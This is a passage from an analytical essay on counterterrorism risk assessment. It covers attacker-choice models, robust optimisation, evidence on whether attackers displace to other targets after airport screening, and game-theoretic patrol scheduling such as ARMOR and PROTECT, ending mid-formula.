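Secrecy helps against both attackers, although a defender who spends heavily on one danger reveals much of the ranking. Brown and Cox point out another difficulty, in the second term of the formula, that secrecy does not help with. Suppose the chance that an attack would succeed varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 100 percent equally likely, and the attacker knows each morning what it is. If he attacks on the first day when it is at least 50 percent, he will succeed 75 percent of the time and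 wait two days on average. If he holds out for at least 90 percent, he will succeed 95 percent of the time and wait ten days on average. The defences are the same in both cases, so an expert who estimates the chance of success from them alone ignores how long the attacker is willing to wait.

### What the attacker can find out

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, and he does not need to know anything about the defender's estimates. Both sides know that attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he will choose whichever is more likely to work. A successful attack on an unguarded target would kill 1 million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget and guard both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either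 to 200,000. The budget goes to measures such as early warning and damage control, so it does not change the chance that an attack succeeds.

If the attacker cannot learn anything more, he will choose B. With no defence, the expected deaths are 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000. Guarding B heavily reduces them to 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000, which saves 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget reduces them to 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000, which saves 480,000. The defender should guard B.

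Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. If it would, which has a 60 percent chance, he carries it out and succeeds. If it would not, he tries A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack using A is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the expected deaths without any defence are (0.6 + 0.12) × 1,000,000 = 720,000.

Guarding B leaves 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.12 × 1,000,000 = 180,000 expected deaths, so it saves 540,000 lives as before. Splitting the budget leaves 0.72 × 200,000 = 144,000 expected deaths, so it saves 576,000. Splitting now saves 36,000 more lives than guarding B, even though the defender has learned nothing new about A or B.

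The attacker's research matters only if it could change which target he chooses. If it could show only that B's chance was 80 or 40 percent and A's was 35 or 25 percent, he would choose B in every case, and the defender should still guard B.

He might instead be able to find out whether each attack would work. If he prefers A when both would work, he attacks by A with probability 0.3 and by B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The rest of the time he knows neither would work and does not attack. The expected deaths in all three cases are as follows.

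| Defence | He can research neither | He can research B | He can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Guard B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The defender faces the fewest attacks when the attacker can research both A and B, because only then might he not attack at all. Brown and Cox conclude that the defender's risk is also lowest then, but the number of deaths is not, because the attacks he gives up after research would have failed anyway. The chance of a successful attack is 72 percent whether he can research B or both, and only 60 percent if he can research neither.

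Probabilities can still be useful in this example. A defender who knew that the attacker could research B could work out that he would choose B with 60 percent probability and A with 40 percent, and split her budget accordingly. Ezell and his colleagues could fairly call that PRA done well. The mistake is to work out the attacker's best choice from what the defender knows and assume that he will make it. Even a defender who avoids this mistake often will not know what the attacker can find out, and in this example the probability that he attempts A could be 0, 30 or 40 percent depending on what he can learn.

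### A record that points the wrong way

A defender who distrusts experts might turn to the record of past attacks. Brown and Cox invented such a record to show how it could mislead her. In their example, some attackers are well trained and others are not, but the defender cannot tell them apart, so she sees only the combined figures for both groups.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
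|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Weak | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A seems about four times as likely to succeed as B, so the defender strengthens her defences against A. But B works better than A for both strong and weak attackers. A has the better overall record only because strong attackers nearly always used it, while weak attackers mostly used B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

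If the new defences drove every attacker to B, and each group's success rate stayed the same, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29 percent to 49 percent. The defender would have expected it to fall to 11 percent.

The example doesn't explain why strong attackers chose A in 1,000 of 1,011 attempts if B is so much better. B may be expensive or slow to prepare, in which case fewer of them would switch to it than calculated. The 91 percent figure is also based on only 11 attempts. Still, the example shows that a defender can have accurate figures for threat and vulnerability and be unable to predict the effect of a new defence.

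### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out alternatives to the department's method. The closest to that method is a decision tree, in which the analyst keeps probabilities for matters of chance but assumes that the terrorist, wherever he has a choice, takes the branch that would do the most damage.

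A defender–attacker–defender model adds the government's own choices. The government first picks a set of defences d, such as which anthrax vaccine to stockpile. The attacker sees them and picks the attack a that will do the most damage. The government then makes its best response m with whatever it bought in advance. It looks for the defences that leave the least damage when each side does the best it can:

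minimum over d of [ maximum over a of { minimum over m of ( damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m) ) } ].

Here damage(d, a) is the expected harm before the response, and mitigation(d, a, m) is the harm that the response prevents. The model is related to the Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other observes that commitment before choosing.

In Brown and Cox's example, the attacker cared only about success, so the defences did not affect his choice. Suppose instead that he wants to kill as many people as possible, can see the defences and can do no research. On their figures, if the defender guards B heavily, B would kill 60,000 people on average and A would kill 300,000, so he switches to A. If she guards A heavily, he chooses B and kills 600,000. If she splits the budget, B would kill 120,000 and A 60,000, so he chooses B. The defender should therefore split the budget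 against this attacker, but guard B against one who ignores the defences.

These models assume that the attacker wants roughly the opposite of what the defender wants. The committee cites a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that this group, at least, wanted to do as much damage as it could. An attacker who wants something else will do no more damage than the model's worst case. The same reasoning partly answers the department's complaint about ignorant terrorists, since an attacker who misjudges the effects of his weapons will do no more damage than one who judges them correctly. But the defender may have spent heavily on preventing an attack that nobody would attempt, and the money might have saved more lives if it had gone toward preventing a cruder one.

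That guarantee covers only attacks that the planners have listed. The National Academies recount how terrorists in 1988 checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta, where security was minimal. Airport staff in Frankfurt and London did not inspect the bag because they assumed that staff in Malta had done so. The bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 after the plane left London. A planner who considered only bags checked in at London would have missed this attack, however carefully she worked out the attacker's best choice.

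The committee recommended finding such gaps through red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. Red teaming is fairly cheap and can expose options that analysts have overlooked, but officials still need a model to decide how to divide a budget among the weaknesses it exposes.

The committee also suggested handling uncertainty about the damage itself by generating many versions of the game with different damage figures, solving each one, and counting how often each choice comes out best. If two attacks are almost equally dangerous, the count will show both, while a single calculation with average figures may show only one.

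### Adversarial risk analysis

Many game-theoretic models require each side to know the other's aims and beliefs. Terrorists conceal theirs, so Rios and Rios Insua drop that requirement in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The defender still needs a probability for each attack. She estimates it by working through the attacker's decision as he might see it, allowing for her uncertainty about what he wants and believes.

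Their worked example concerns undercover marshals on airliners. The defender scores outcomes from 0 to 100. If no hijacking succeeds, the score is 100 without marshals and 80 with them, the difference reflecting their cost. A successful hijacking scores 10 without marshals and 0 with them. The defender doesn't know how likely terrorists are to attempt a hijacking, but an attempt would succeed 80 percent of the time without marshals and 10 percent of the time with them.

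She therefore writes down ranges for how much the terrorists would value a success and how likely they think they are to succeed. A computer draws one value from each range, works out whether a terrorist with those values would attempt a hijacking, and repeats this 10,000 times. She considers two kinds of terrorist. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she is facing the first kind, which makes the attempt in 84 percent of the draws. The second kind does so in 39 percent. The overall chance of an attempt is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39, or about 75 percent. At that probability, using marshals scores 74 on average and going without them scores 46, so she should use them.

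She can also check how much the decision depends on the 75 percent estimate. If q is the chance of an attempt, using marshals scores 80 − 8q and going without them scores 100 − 72q. Using marshals scores higher whenever q is above about 31 percent, so the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

The method leads to an infinite regress. Whether terrorists attempt a hijacking depends on whether they expect marshals, which depends on what they think the defender expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua follow the chain until the defender has no more information to add. The defender then uses a distribution that expresses ignorance, such as one that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and tries others to see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, she needs more information before she can rely on it.

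Adversarial risk analysis still relies on experts' guesses, but about terrorists' desires and beliefs rather than their choices. The experts must also assume that terrorists pick whatever best serves their aims. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as showing that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and fighters slightly worse than chance, and a defender has no obvious reason to trust them more about such people's private beliefs. The advantage of the method is that, where the attacker can see what the defender has done, the computer calculates a separate probability of attack for each defence, which is what the committee wanted from the department.

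### Planning for a range of possible beliefs

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender lists every set of attack probabilities consistent with what she knows, rather than looking for a single correct probability, and chooses the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In their example, she may not know whether the attacker can research neither attack, only B, or both. At worst, guarding A leaves 612,000 expected deaths, guarding B leaves 342,000, and splitting the budget leaves 144,000. She should split the budget, and she can decide this without knowing what the attacker can research.

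Splitting the budget is cautious, but if the attacker can research neither attack, it leads to 60,000 more deaths on average than guarding B. Suppose the defender has narrowed the possibilities to two: the attacker can research B, or he can research neither. Splitting then saves more lives on average than guarding B only if the chance that he can research B is above 62.5 percent. Under robust optimisation, she would split the budget even if she put that chance at 10 percent. That is sensible if the 10 percent is little more than a guess, but wasteful if it is based on good intelligence.

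The result also depends on which possible attacker beliefs the defender puts on her list. If she leaves out something the attacker knows, he could do more damage than in the worst case she prepared for. If she includes every belief he could hold, she may spread the budget so thinly that it protects nothing well.

Some spending avoids much of the problem because its value depends less on which attack comes. Brown and Cox recommend that officials put less effort into guessing where terrorists will strike and more into building systems that keep working or recover quickly. For an electricity grid, this means finding out which losses could cause a blackout like the accidental one across the north-eastern United States in 2003, and adding spare capacity where it would prevent one. The grid would also cope better with storms and breakdowns. The 2008 committee noted that better communications and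 recovery plans can reduce the harm from biological, chemical and radioactive attacks, while a measure against one kind of attack may only lead the attacker to change his plans.

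## Whether attackers switch when one target is defended

An attacker who finds one target guarded may switch to an unguarded one. Economists call this substitution, and criminologists call it displacement. If every attacker did this, defending a single place would change only who got hurt. Researchers have looked for this switching in terrorism and ordinary crime, and airline passenger screening is one of the most closely studied cases.

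### Hijackings before and after 1973

Hijackers targeted American airliners eight times between 1961 and 1967, and 124 times between 1968 and 1972, counting failed attempts. In 1970 the major airlines responded by using weapon detectors on passengers who fitted a profile, and armed marshals began riding on selected flights. From 5 January 1973 the airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage. There was one hijacking that year, and only ten more by September 1976.

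Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, tried to work out how much of this fall came from better security. He compared the number of hijackings in each quarter with a hijacker's chance of capture, the chance of prison if caught, and the usual sentence. Hijackings were rarer when these risks were higher. The share of hijackers caught within a year rose from 15 percent in 1968 to 60 percent in 1972, and was 100 percent from 1973. Using only the data up to 1972, Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings by late 1976 without compulsory screening and with the chance of capture still at its 1972 level.

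Some observers thought that hijacking was a fad that would have died out anyway, and Landes tested this by using foreign hijackings to measure the fad. There were 19 hijackings outside the United States in 1961–67, 174 in 1968–72 and 56 after that. He calculated that halving the foreign hijackings in the peak years would have meant 19 to 23 fewer American ones, while catching 80 percent of American hijackers in those years, instead of 45 percent, would have meant 68 to 78 fewer. He also found that the American risks of capture and punishment had no significant effect on hijackings abroad. If those risks had only happened to rise as the fad faded, they would probably have been correlated with the fall in foreign hijackings too.

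A treaty is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in hijackings. On 15 February 1973, six weeks after screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. Dugan, Lafree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after it made hijacking a crime. But the share of hijackers heading for Cuba had already dropped from 96 percent in 1969 to 25 percent in 1972, so Landes doubted that the treaty explained much of the fall.

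Screening cost about $194 million more than the security it replaced, in 1974 dollars. Landes put the cost of each hijacking prevented at $3.24 million to $9.25 million, depending partly on how much of the reduction in hijackings was due to the treaty. He had no figures for passengers' time, and he did not count any other attacks that would-be hijackers carried out instead.

### Kidnappings, assassinations and embassies

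Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for switching between types of attack. They took quarterly counts of each type of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988 and used a vector autoregression, which forecasts each count from the recent counts of all the types. This allows for any tendency of one type to rise as another falls. They added a term for each new policy, starting in the quarter when the policy began. For example, if the earlier pattern predicts ten kidnappings a quarter and there are steadily fourteen after metal detectors are introduced, the estimated effect of the detectors is four extra kidnappings a quarter.

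Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings, so detectors also seem to have prevented some attacks away from airports.

The United States strengthened its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985. Enders and Sandler found that, in the long run, this led to fewer barricade missions but more assassinations. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that attackers turned to American diplomats outside the compounds, and that the kidnappings that replaced hijackings in the 1970s caused more casualties than the hijackings had.

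The timing of these changes fits substitution well, but we can't tell from the counts whether the same people were responsible. Many hijackers before 1973 just wanted to get to Cuba, and probably few of them turned to kidnapping or assassination when they could no longer take a gun on board. Other groups may have increased their kidnappings for unrelated reasons. Quarterly data also can't separate the effect of the detectors from that of the Cuban treaty, because both date from the first quarter of 1973.

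In *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a policy with even moderate rigour. They combined the results of five studies of airport security. Tighter security was associated with about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to evaluations of crime programmes. Both changes were statistically significant, but the change in the total was not.

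The total is too uncertain to rule out a gain or a loss, so it does not show that detectors achieved nothing. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely cover the same attacks. The figure of 6.8 also combines deaths with bombings and kidnappings, so it is not a count of attacks alone. In NSF's *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*, Sandler made the stronger claim that terror had increased as security measures were heightened, which the combined studies do not establish. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had earlier compared four policies and judged metal detectors the most successful.

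### Groups that had attacked aviation before

To exclude hijackers who only wanted to reach Cuba, Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. If screening pushed anyone into other kinds of attack, it should have been these groups. Hsu and Apel compared trends in the groups' other attacks before and after screening began, looking separately at methods, targets and weapons.

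Hsu and Apel found that the groups' attacks rose in some categories and fell in others, where the airport detectors seem to have reduced attacks outside airports too. They argue that whether attackers switch depends on the particular features of an attack, such as the weapon it needs. Their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that terrorists simply move a fixed amount of violence from one target to the next, but it does not show that substitution was rare. The comparison also has a short baseline, because the Global Terrorism Database, which they used, starts in 1970, only three years before screening became compulsory in the United States.

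Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, had already used the same database to test three measures that made attacks harder to carry out, and found no displacement in most comparisons. The disagreement with Enders and Sandler is therefore partly about how often substitution happens, since both sides accept that it sometimes does.

### Ordinary crime

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made a particular crime harder or riskier, such as better locks or lighting. They found signs of displacement in 26 percent of the 574 observations of whether crime had moved. In 27 percent they found the opposite, a fall in crime that the measure had not targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. For example, burglars who hear that the police are watching one street may stay away from the next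 street too.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by what might have changed.

| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Spread of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and spread of benefits are almost equally common overall only because nearly half the observations concern place. In the other four rows combined, displacement appears in 28 percent of observations and a spread of benefits in 17 percent. Changes of target or method are the main worry in guarding against terrorists, and the evidence on them is thinner and less encouraging than the overall figures suggest.

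The percentages also do not measure how much crime moved. Two reviewers read each evaluation and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or its opposite. A small rise in crime on the next street could be due to chance. In *Appendix A*, the Center advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide.

Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented. When crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction at the original site, so the measures were still worthwhile. This comparison covered only changes in where crime happened.

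Later reviews found similar results. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) identified 44 studies of police work concentrated on small areas and could combine the results of 16. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas. It also tended to fall in the surrounding areas, but that change was not significant. A 2014 review of measures covering larger areas combined 20 studies and found no significant overall rise or fall in crime in the surrounding areas.

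All these reviews can miss some displaced crime. The Center points out that offenders may move to a district whose records the researchers cannot get, or switch to crimes that victims seldom report or that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. If a street robber started stealing card numbers from people in another country, his old neighbourhood would look safer and no nearby district would look worse.

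### Working out the net benefit

To judge a defence as a whole, a planner has to add up its effects everywhere:

net benefit = harm prevented at the target − harm moved elsewhere + benefits spread elsewhere.

Each term is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the defence, and the planner has to estimate the second. Suppose police step up patrols in a neighbourhood that had 100 burglaries last year, and this year it has 60. Over the same period, burglary in the rest of the city, well away from the patrols, fell by 10 percent. The neighbourhood would probably have had 90 burglaries without the extra patrols, which suggests they prevented 30.

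The district to the north also had 100 burglaries last year and has 98 this year. That looks like a small improvement, but it should have had 90, so about 8 burglaries have probably moved there. The district to the south went from 50 to 42 when it should have had 45, a spread benefit of 3. The net benefit is

30 − 8 + 3 = 25 burglaries prevented.

Counting burglaries works because one burglary does about as much harm as another on average. Terrorist attacks vary much more. If the combined airport figures are accurate, there were 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period. If each of those other attacks did as much harm as a hijacking, the net effect would be a loss equal to about half a hijacking (6.25 − 6.8 = −0.55). If each did half as much harm, the net effect would be a gain equal to preventing 2.85 hijackings (6.25 − 3.4). If each did twice as much, it would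 be a loss equal to 7.35 hijackings (6.25 − 13.6).

More generally, suppose a defence stops N attacks, a share s of them reappear elsewhere, and each of those does r times as much harm as the attack it replaces. If no benefits spread, then

net benefit = N × (1 − s × r).

If attackers replace a quarter of the blocked attacks with new ones, the defence still reduces total harm as long as the new attacks are less than four times as harmful as the old ones. If they replace all of them, it reduces total harm only if the new attacks are less harmful than the old ones. A defence can therefore be worthwhile even when every attack is displaced, as when burglars turn to shoplifting.

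### What makes switching likely

Whether attackers switch targets depends heavily on how committed they are to their goal. The Center's guide says that career criminals and people who steal to pay for drugs are more likely to look for another opportunity than people who took an easy opportunity. In interviews that the criminologists Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43 percent of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them, and some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and went home. A political group that has planned a campaign for years is unlikely to give up after one setback.

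To switch targets, an attacker also has to know of an alternative. Offenders tend to stick to places and methods they know, so displaced crime usually occurs near the original site and resembles the original crime. Planners can often guess where it will move by considering what else the attacker already knows how to do. For instance, attackers who know where a diplomat lives can attack the home instead of a guarded embassy.

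For attackers to switch, the alternative must also not be too difficult or dangerous. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to firms. If one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they turn to similar kinds that require fewer. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and researchers found no sign that the thieves had switched to bank robbery, which is much more dangerous.

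Hijackers who planned to escape by parachute had no easy alternative once that method was blocked. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper took $200,000 in ransom and parachuted from an airliner, and nobody has found him. According to Landes, seventeen others tried to copy him and all of them failed. All the jumps were from Boeing 727s and DC-9s, whose rear doors could be opened in flight until a modification prevented it. After that, a hijacker would have had to jump from a forward door and risk hitting the plane, and nobody tried another parachute hijacking after 1972.

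The time available for planning affects the other three conditions. A thief with one free evening may go home if he finds the door locked, while a group with a year can study other targets and learn new skills. But switching may take little time if the alternative is simple. *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016) reports that, according to Turkish officials, the attackers at Istanbul's main airport in June 2016 first tried to enter the terminal, were turned away at screening, and then came back armed.

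Attackers can take longer to find a way past the defence itself. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a new wave of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, in which some hijackers carried plastic guns that detectors missed and others threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid they said was inflammable. Someone who evaluated the detectors in 1976 would have seen none of this, and most evaluations of crime prevention also cover only a short period.

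### Rare and highly capable attackers

These studies mostly describe common offenders, because these offenders supply most of the data. Suppose a new defence stops 100 attackers who would each have done the same amount of harm. Ninety-nine give up, and one finds another target, where he does 200 times that amount. A researcher counting incidents would report 1 percent displacement and call the defence a success, although the total harm has doubled.

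Rare attacks also leave too few cases for statistics. Suppose a group carries out one major attack every ten years on average, and a badly chosen defence drives it to easier targets, which it attacks every five years on average. The expected number of attacks over the next 20 years then rises from two to four. But even at the old rate, there would be about a one in seven chance of four or more attacks, so 20 years of records could not show with any confidence that the defence had made things worse.

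Nineteen men seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, 28 years after the United States began screening passengers, and killed almost 3,000 people. The airport studies that Lum and colleagues combined used data that ended in 1988 or 1996, and no one could have predicted an attack on that scale from their average effects.

Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, found no support for the prediction that stronger defences inside the United States would lead to more attacks on American targets elsewhere. The result is evidence against the idea that attackers, even committed groups, automatically switch targets. It is weaker evidence about the effect of defences alone, because the United States was also hunting al-Qaeda's leaders and destroying its camps, and a group with fewer people and less money may attack less everywhere.

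A capable attacker can also respond in ways that researchers did not think to count. He may wait several years, recruit an employee at the target, or choose a kind of target that nobody has attacked before. The 26 percent displacement rate is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that such an attacker will switch. A planner would do better to ask how committed he is, what else he knows how to attack, how hard it would be for him to switch, and how long he can wait.

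## Placing defences against an opponent who watches

A patient attacker can watch an airport for weeks, learn which roads the police check on which days, and choose his road and day accordingly. Researchers model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy first. That policy can be a mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities.

### One guard and two targets

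Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets, A (worth 10) and B (worth 4). A strike destroys an unguarded target but does no damage to a guarded one.

If the danger is a hazard such as fire, equally likely to strike either target, she should always guard A. She then loses nothing if the fire strikes A and 4 if it strikes B, so her expected loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. Each day she guards B instead, that day's expected loss rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

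If the defender always guards A, an attacker who watches will strike B and she will lose 4. If she always guards B, he will strike A and she will lose 10.

Suppose instead that she guards A with probability p and B the rest of the time. The attacker knows p, but has to choose his target before he can find out where the guard is that day. A strike on A succeeds only when the guard is at B, so it costs her 10(1 − p) on average. A strike on B costs her 4p. He will choose whichever is larger, so she does best by making them equal:

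10(1 − p) = 4p, which gives p = 10/14 = 5/7.

She then loses 20/7 on average, or about 2.9, whichever target is attacked. Her expected loss from the hazard is the same, because it always hits one of the two targets.

| Policy | Expected loss to the hazard | Expected loss to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 2 | 4 |
| Always guard B | 5 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin | 3.5 | 5 |
| Guard A with probability 5/7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

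Compared with always guarding A, the mixed strategy loses about 1.1 less against the attacker but about 0.9 more against the hazard. This trade-off matters to a defender who doesn't know which of them she faces. The coin toss does worse than always guarding A in both cases, because it leaves the valuable target open half the time.

The choice also has to be unpredictable. If the guard stands at A from Monday to Friday and at B at weekends, the proportions are right, but the attacker can strike A on a Saturday, and the defender loses 10. If he can see where the guard is before he strikes, no mixture helps, because he will always hit the other target. The best she can do then is keep the guard at A and lose 4.

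In this example the attacker gains what the defender loses. When their interests are not exactly opposed, a defender can gain by committing openly to a policy. An and Tambe give the following game in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
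| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader should play a, which gives her more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 3. If she commits to b, he plays d and she gets 4. If she commits to tossing a coin between a and b, c gives him 0.5 on average and d gives him 1, so he still plays d, and she averages 4.5. She can raise the probability of a to just under two-thirds and he will still play d, which brings her average close to 4.67.

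### Airports, flights and harbours

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to stop cars on the roads into the airport, and in November they began using it to assign dog patrols to the eight terminals. Before ARMOR, the police alternated between checkpoints, according to *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues). *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the old sequence repeated and each checkpoint stayed in place all day, so an attacker could work out which road the police would check on a given date.

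ARMOR uses a score for each combination of police action and attack, based on the damage an attacker could do from a given road and the chance that a checkpoint there would catch him, which is lower in heavy traffic. The police also estimate how likely they are to face each of several types of attacker, such as a well-financed terrorist or an amateur. ARMOR works out how each type would respond to every mixed strategy, finds the strategy with the best average score for the police, and draws the schedule at random from it.

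Suppose the police can check two of three roads, and only the first two lead to valuable targets. ARMOR might choose that pair 70 percent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 percent of the time. The third road would have a checkpoint 30 percent of the time, so an attacker couldn't count on finding it open. Officers with fresh intelligence can force or forbid a checkpoint, and the program warns them if the change departs sharply from the strategy it calculated.

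The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a related program, IRIS, for international flights since October 2009. The service has a harder problem than the airport police because it must cover thousands of flights a day with few marshals, and each marshal needs time to board, fly and get off before the next flight. There are so many possible schedules that the programmers had to replace ARMOR's method of solving the game with a faster one.

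In April 2011 the Coast Guard began using a third program, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the Port of Boston. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, explain that a risk analysis company gave each target a value based on possible deaths, injuries and economic damage. The programmers first planned routes from target to target, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and seemed to micromanage the crews, so they grouped nearby targets into patrol areas instead. Each schedule sets when a crew leaves, which areas it visits and what it does in each, and every patrol starts and ends at the base. A crew that stays longer in an area is more likely to catch an attacker there but has less time for other areas.

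Random schedules can look wrong to the people who use them. One user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and asked whether the program was broken. The program picked each starting hour at random from 24, so any given hour had a (23/24)^60, or about 8 percent, chance of never coming up in 60 patrols. On average, about two of the 24 hours would be missing. The programmers eventually wrote a briefing on probability for users.

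### What the evaluations measured

The developers of these programs carried out or reported most of the evaluations themselves. They first compared ARMOR's schedules with schedules that gave every option the same chance. For one Friday, Pita and colleagues calculated that three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR would score 1.37, while six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability would score −1.47. The comparison assumes the scores and the attackers' reasoning, so it doesn't test whether either is realistic. Choosing with equal probability is also a weak baseline, as the coin toss between A and B suggests.

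In some tests, changing the inputs had little or no effect on the recommended plan. When Pita and colleagues varied the share of one of two attacker types from 10 to 90 percent, the recommended mix of checkpoints did not change. Taylor and colleagues report that quadrupling the police's loss from a successful attack changed the plan slightly with two checkpoints and not at all with one or three. They caution that other changes in the scores could alter the schedule a great deal.

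The developers also paid volunteers to play the attackers in a game about pirates guarding treasure. Players saw the possible rewards and, in some versions, the probability that each target was guarded, and then picked a target. In every version, ARMOR's strategies did better than guarding all targets with equal probability. The game tested these strategies against people who do not calculate perfectly, but volunteers playing for small sums may choose differently from terrorists who have prepared for months.

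Police found firearms in seven stops at the airport in January 2009, which led to five arrests. In one stop they found 16 handguns, a pistol, four rifles and an assault rifle. But nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, and most people who carry a gun in a car are not planning to attack an airport. A bigger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints at once instead of one, so they would probably have found more guns with any schedule.

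The airport police director said ARMOR "makes travelers safer", and Israeli transport-security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. Police and security experts can spot an obvious flaw that the mathematics misses, but their opinions don't measure how much the risk fell.

In Boston, An and colleagues compared patrols before and after PROTECT. Before, patrols dipped on the second day of each week and peaked on the fifth, and crews did not consistently visit the most valuable areas more often than others. Under PROTECT, the second-day dip disappeared and the most valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. This is good evidence that the program changed the patrols as its designers intended.

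The Coast Guard also set up a team of mock attackers, who took on the aims, skills and resources of people linked to al-Qaeda and judged that the patrols would deter them more strongly under PROTECT than before. Crews began to report some illicit activity in the port, where none had been documented before, and companies there said the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere, although it had no more boats. But the mock attackers had also taught the crews how to patrol better, so the improvement may owe as much to that training as to the schedules. An and colleagues report the team's judgement of deterrence, not results from staged attacks like those that guards at nuclear plants face.

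None of this shows that there were fewer attacks. Terrorist attacks on any one port are so rare that a decade without one would be likely with or without better patrols. Comparing results with the patrols switched on and off would take far too long and, as Taylor and colleagues point out, might be unethical. They also say that deterrence is generally impossible to measure directly, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. The same problem applies to the air marshals' program. According to *Security Applications* (2009), an article by the developers of ARMOR and IRIS, ideal controlled experiments are often impossible once a system is in use, and laboratory tests leave out features of the real problem.

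Taylor and colleagues count ARMOR as a success if it drives an attacker to another target, because its purpose is to protect one airport. That standard is fair for the airport's police chief, but a national government would also have to count the harm done at the other target.

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a survey by researchers who helped develop the method, ranks these programs among the most successful practical uses of game theory. The claim is reasonable if success is measured by adoption. An and Tambe, writing no later than January 2018, described ARMOR and IRIS as still in use, and PROTECT as scheduling patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. They said only that the Transportation Security Administration had tested GUARDS, a related program for security inside airports. It is unclear whether any of these agencies still uses the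 programs in 2026.

### Attackers who choose badly

ARMOR's calculations assume that each attacker picks the best target for him. PROTECT's designers thought this unrealistic and used quantal response, a model of an imperfect chooser, who picks better options more often but not always. If U_i is the attacker's expected gain from target i, he chooses it with probability

q_i = e^(λU_i) / (e^(λU_1) + e^(λU_2) + … + e^(λU_n)),

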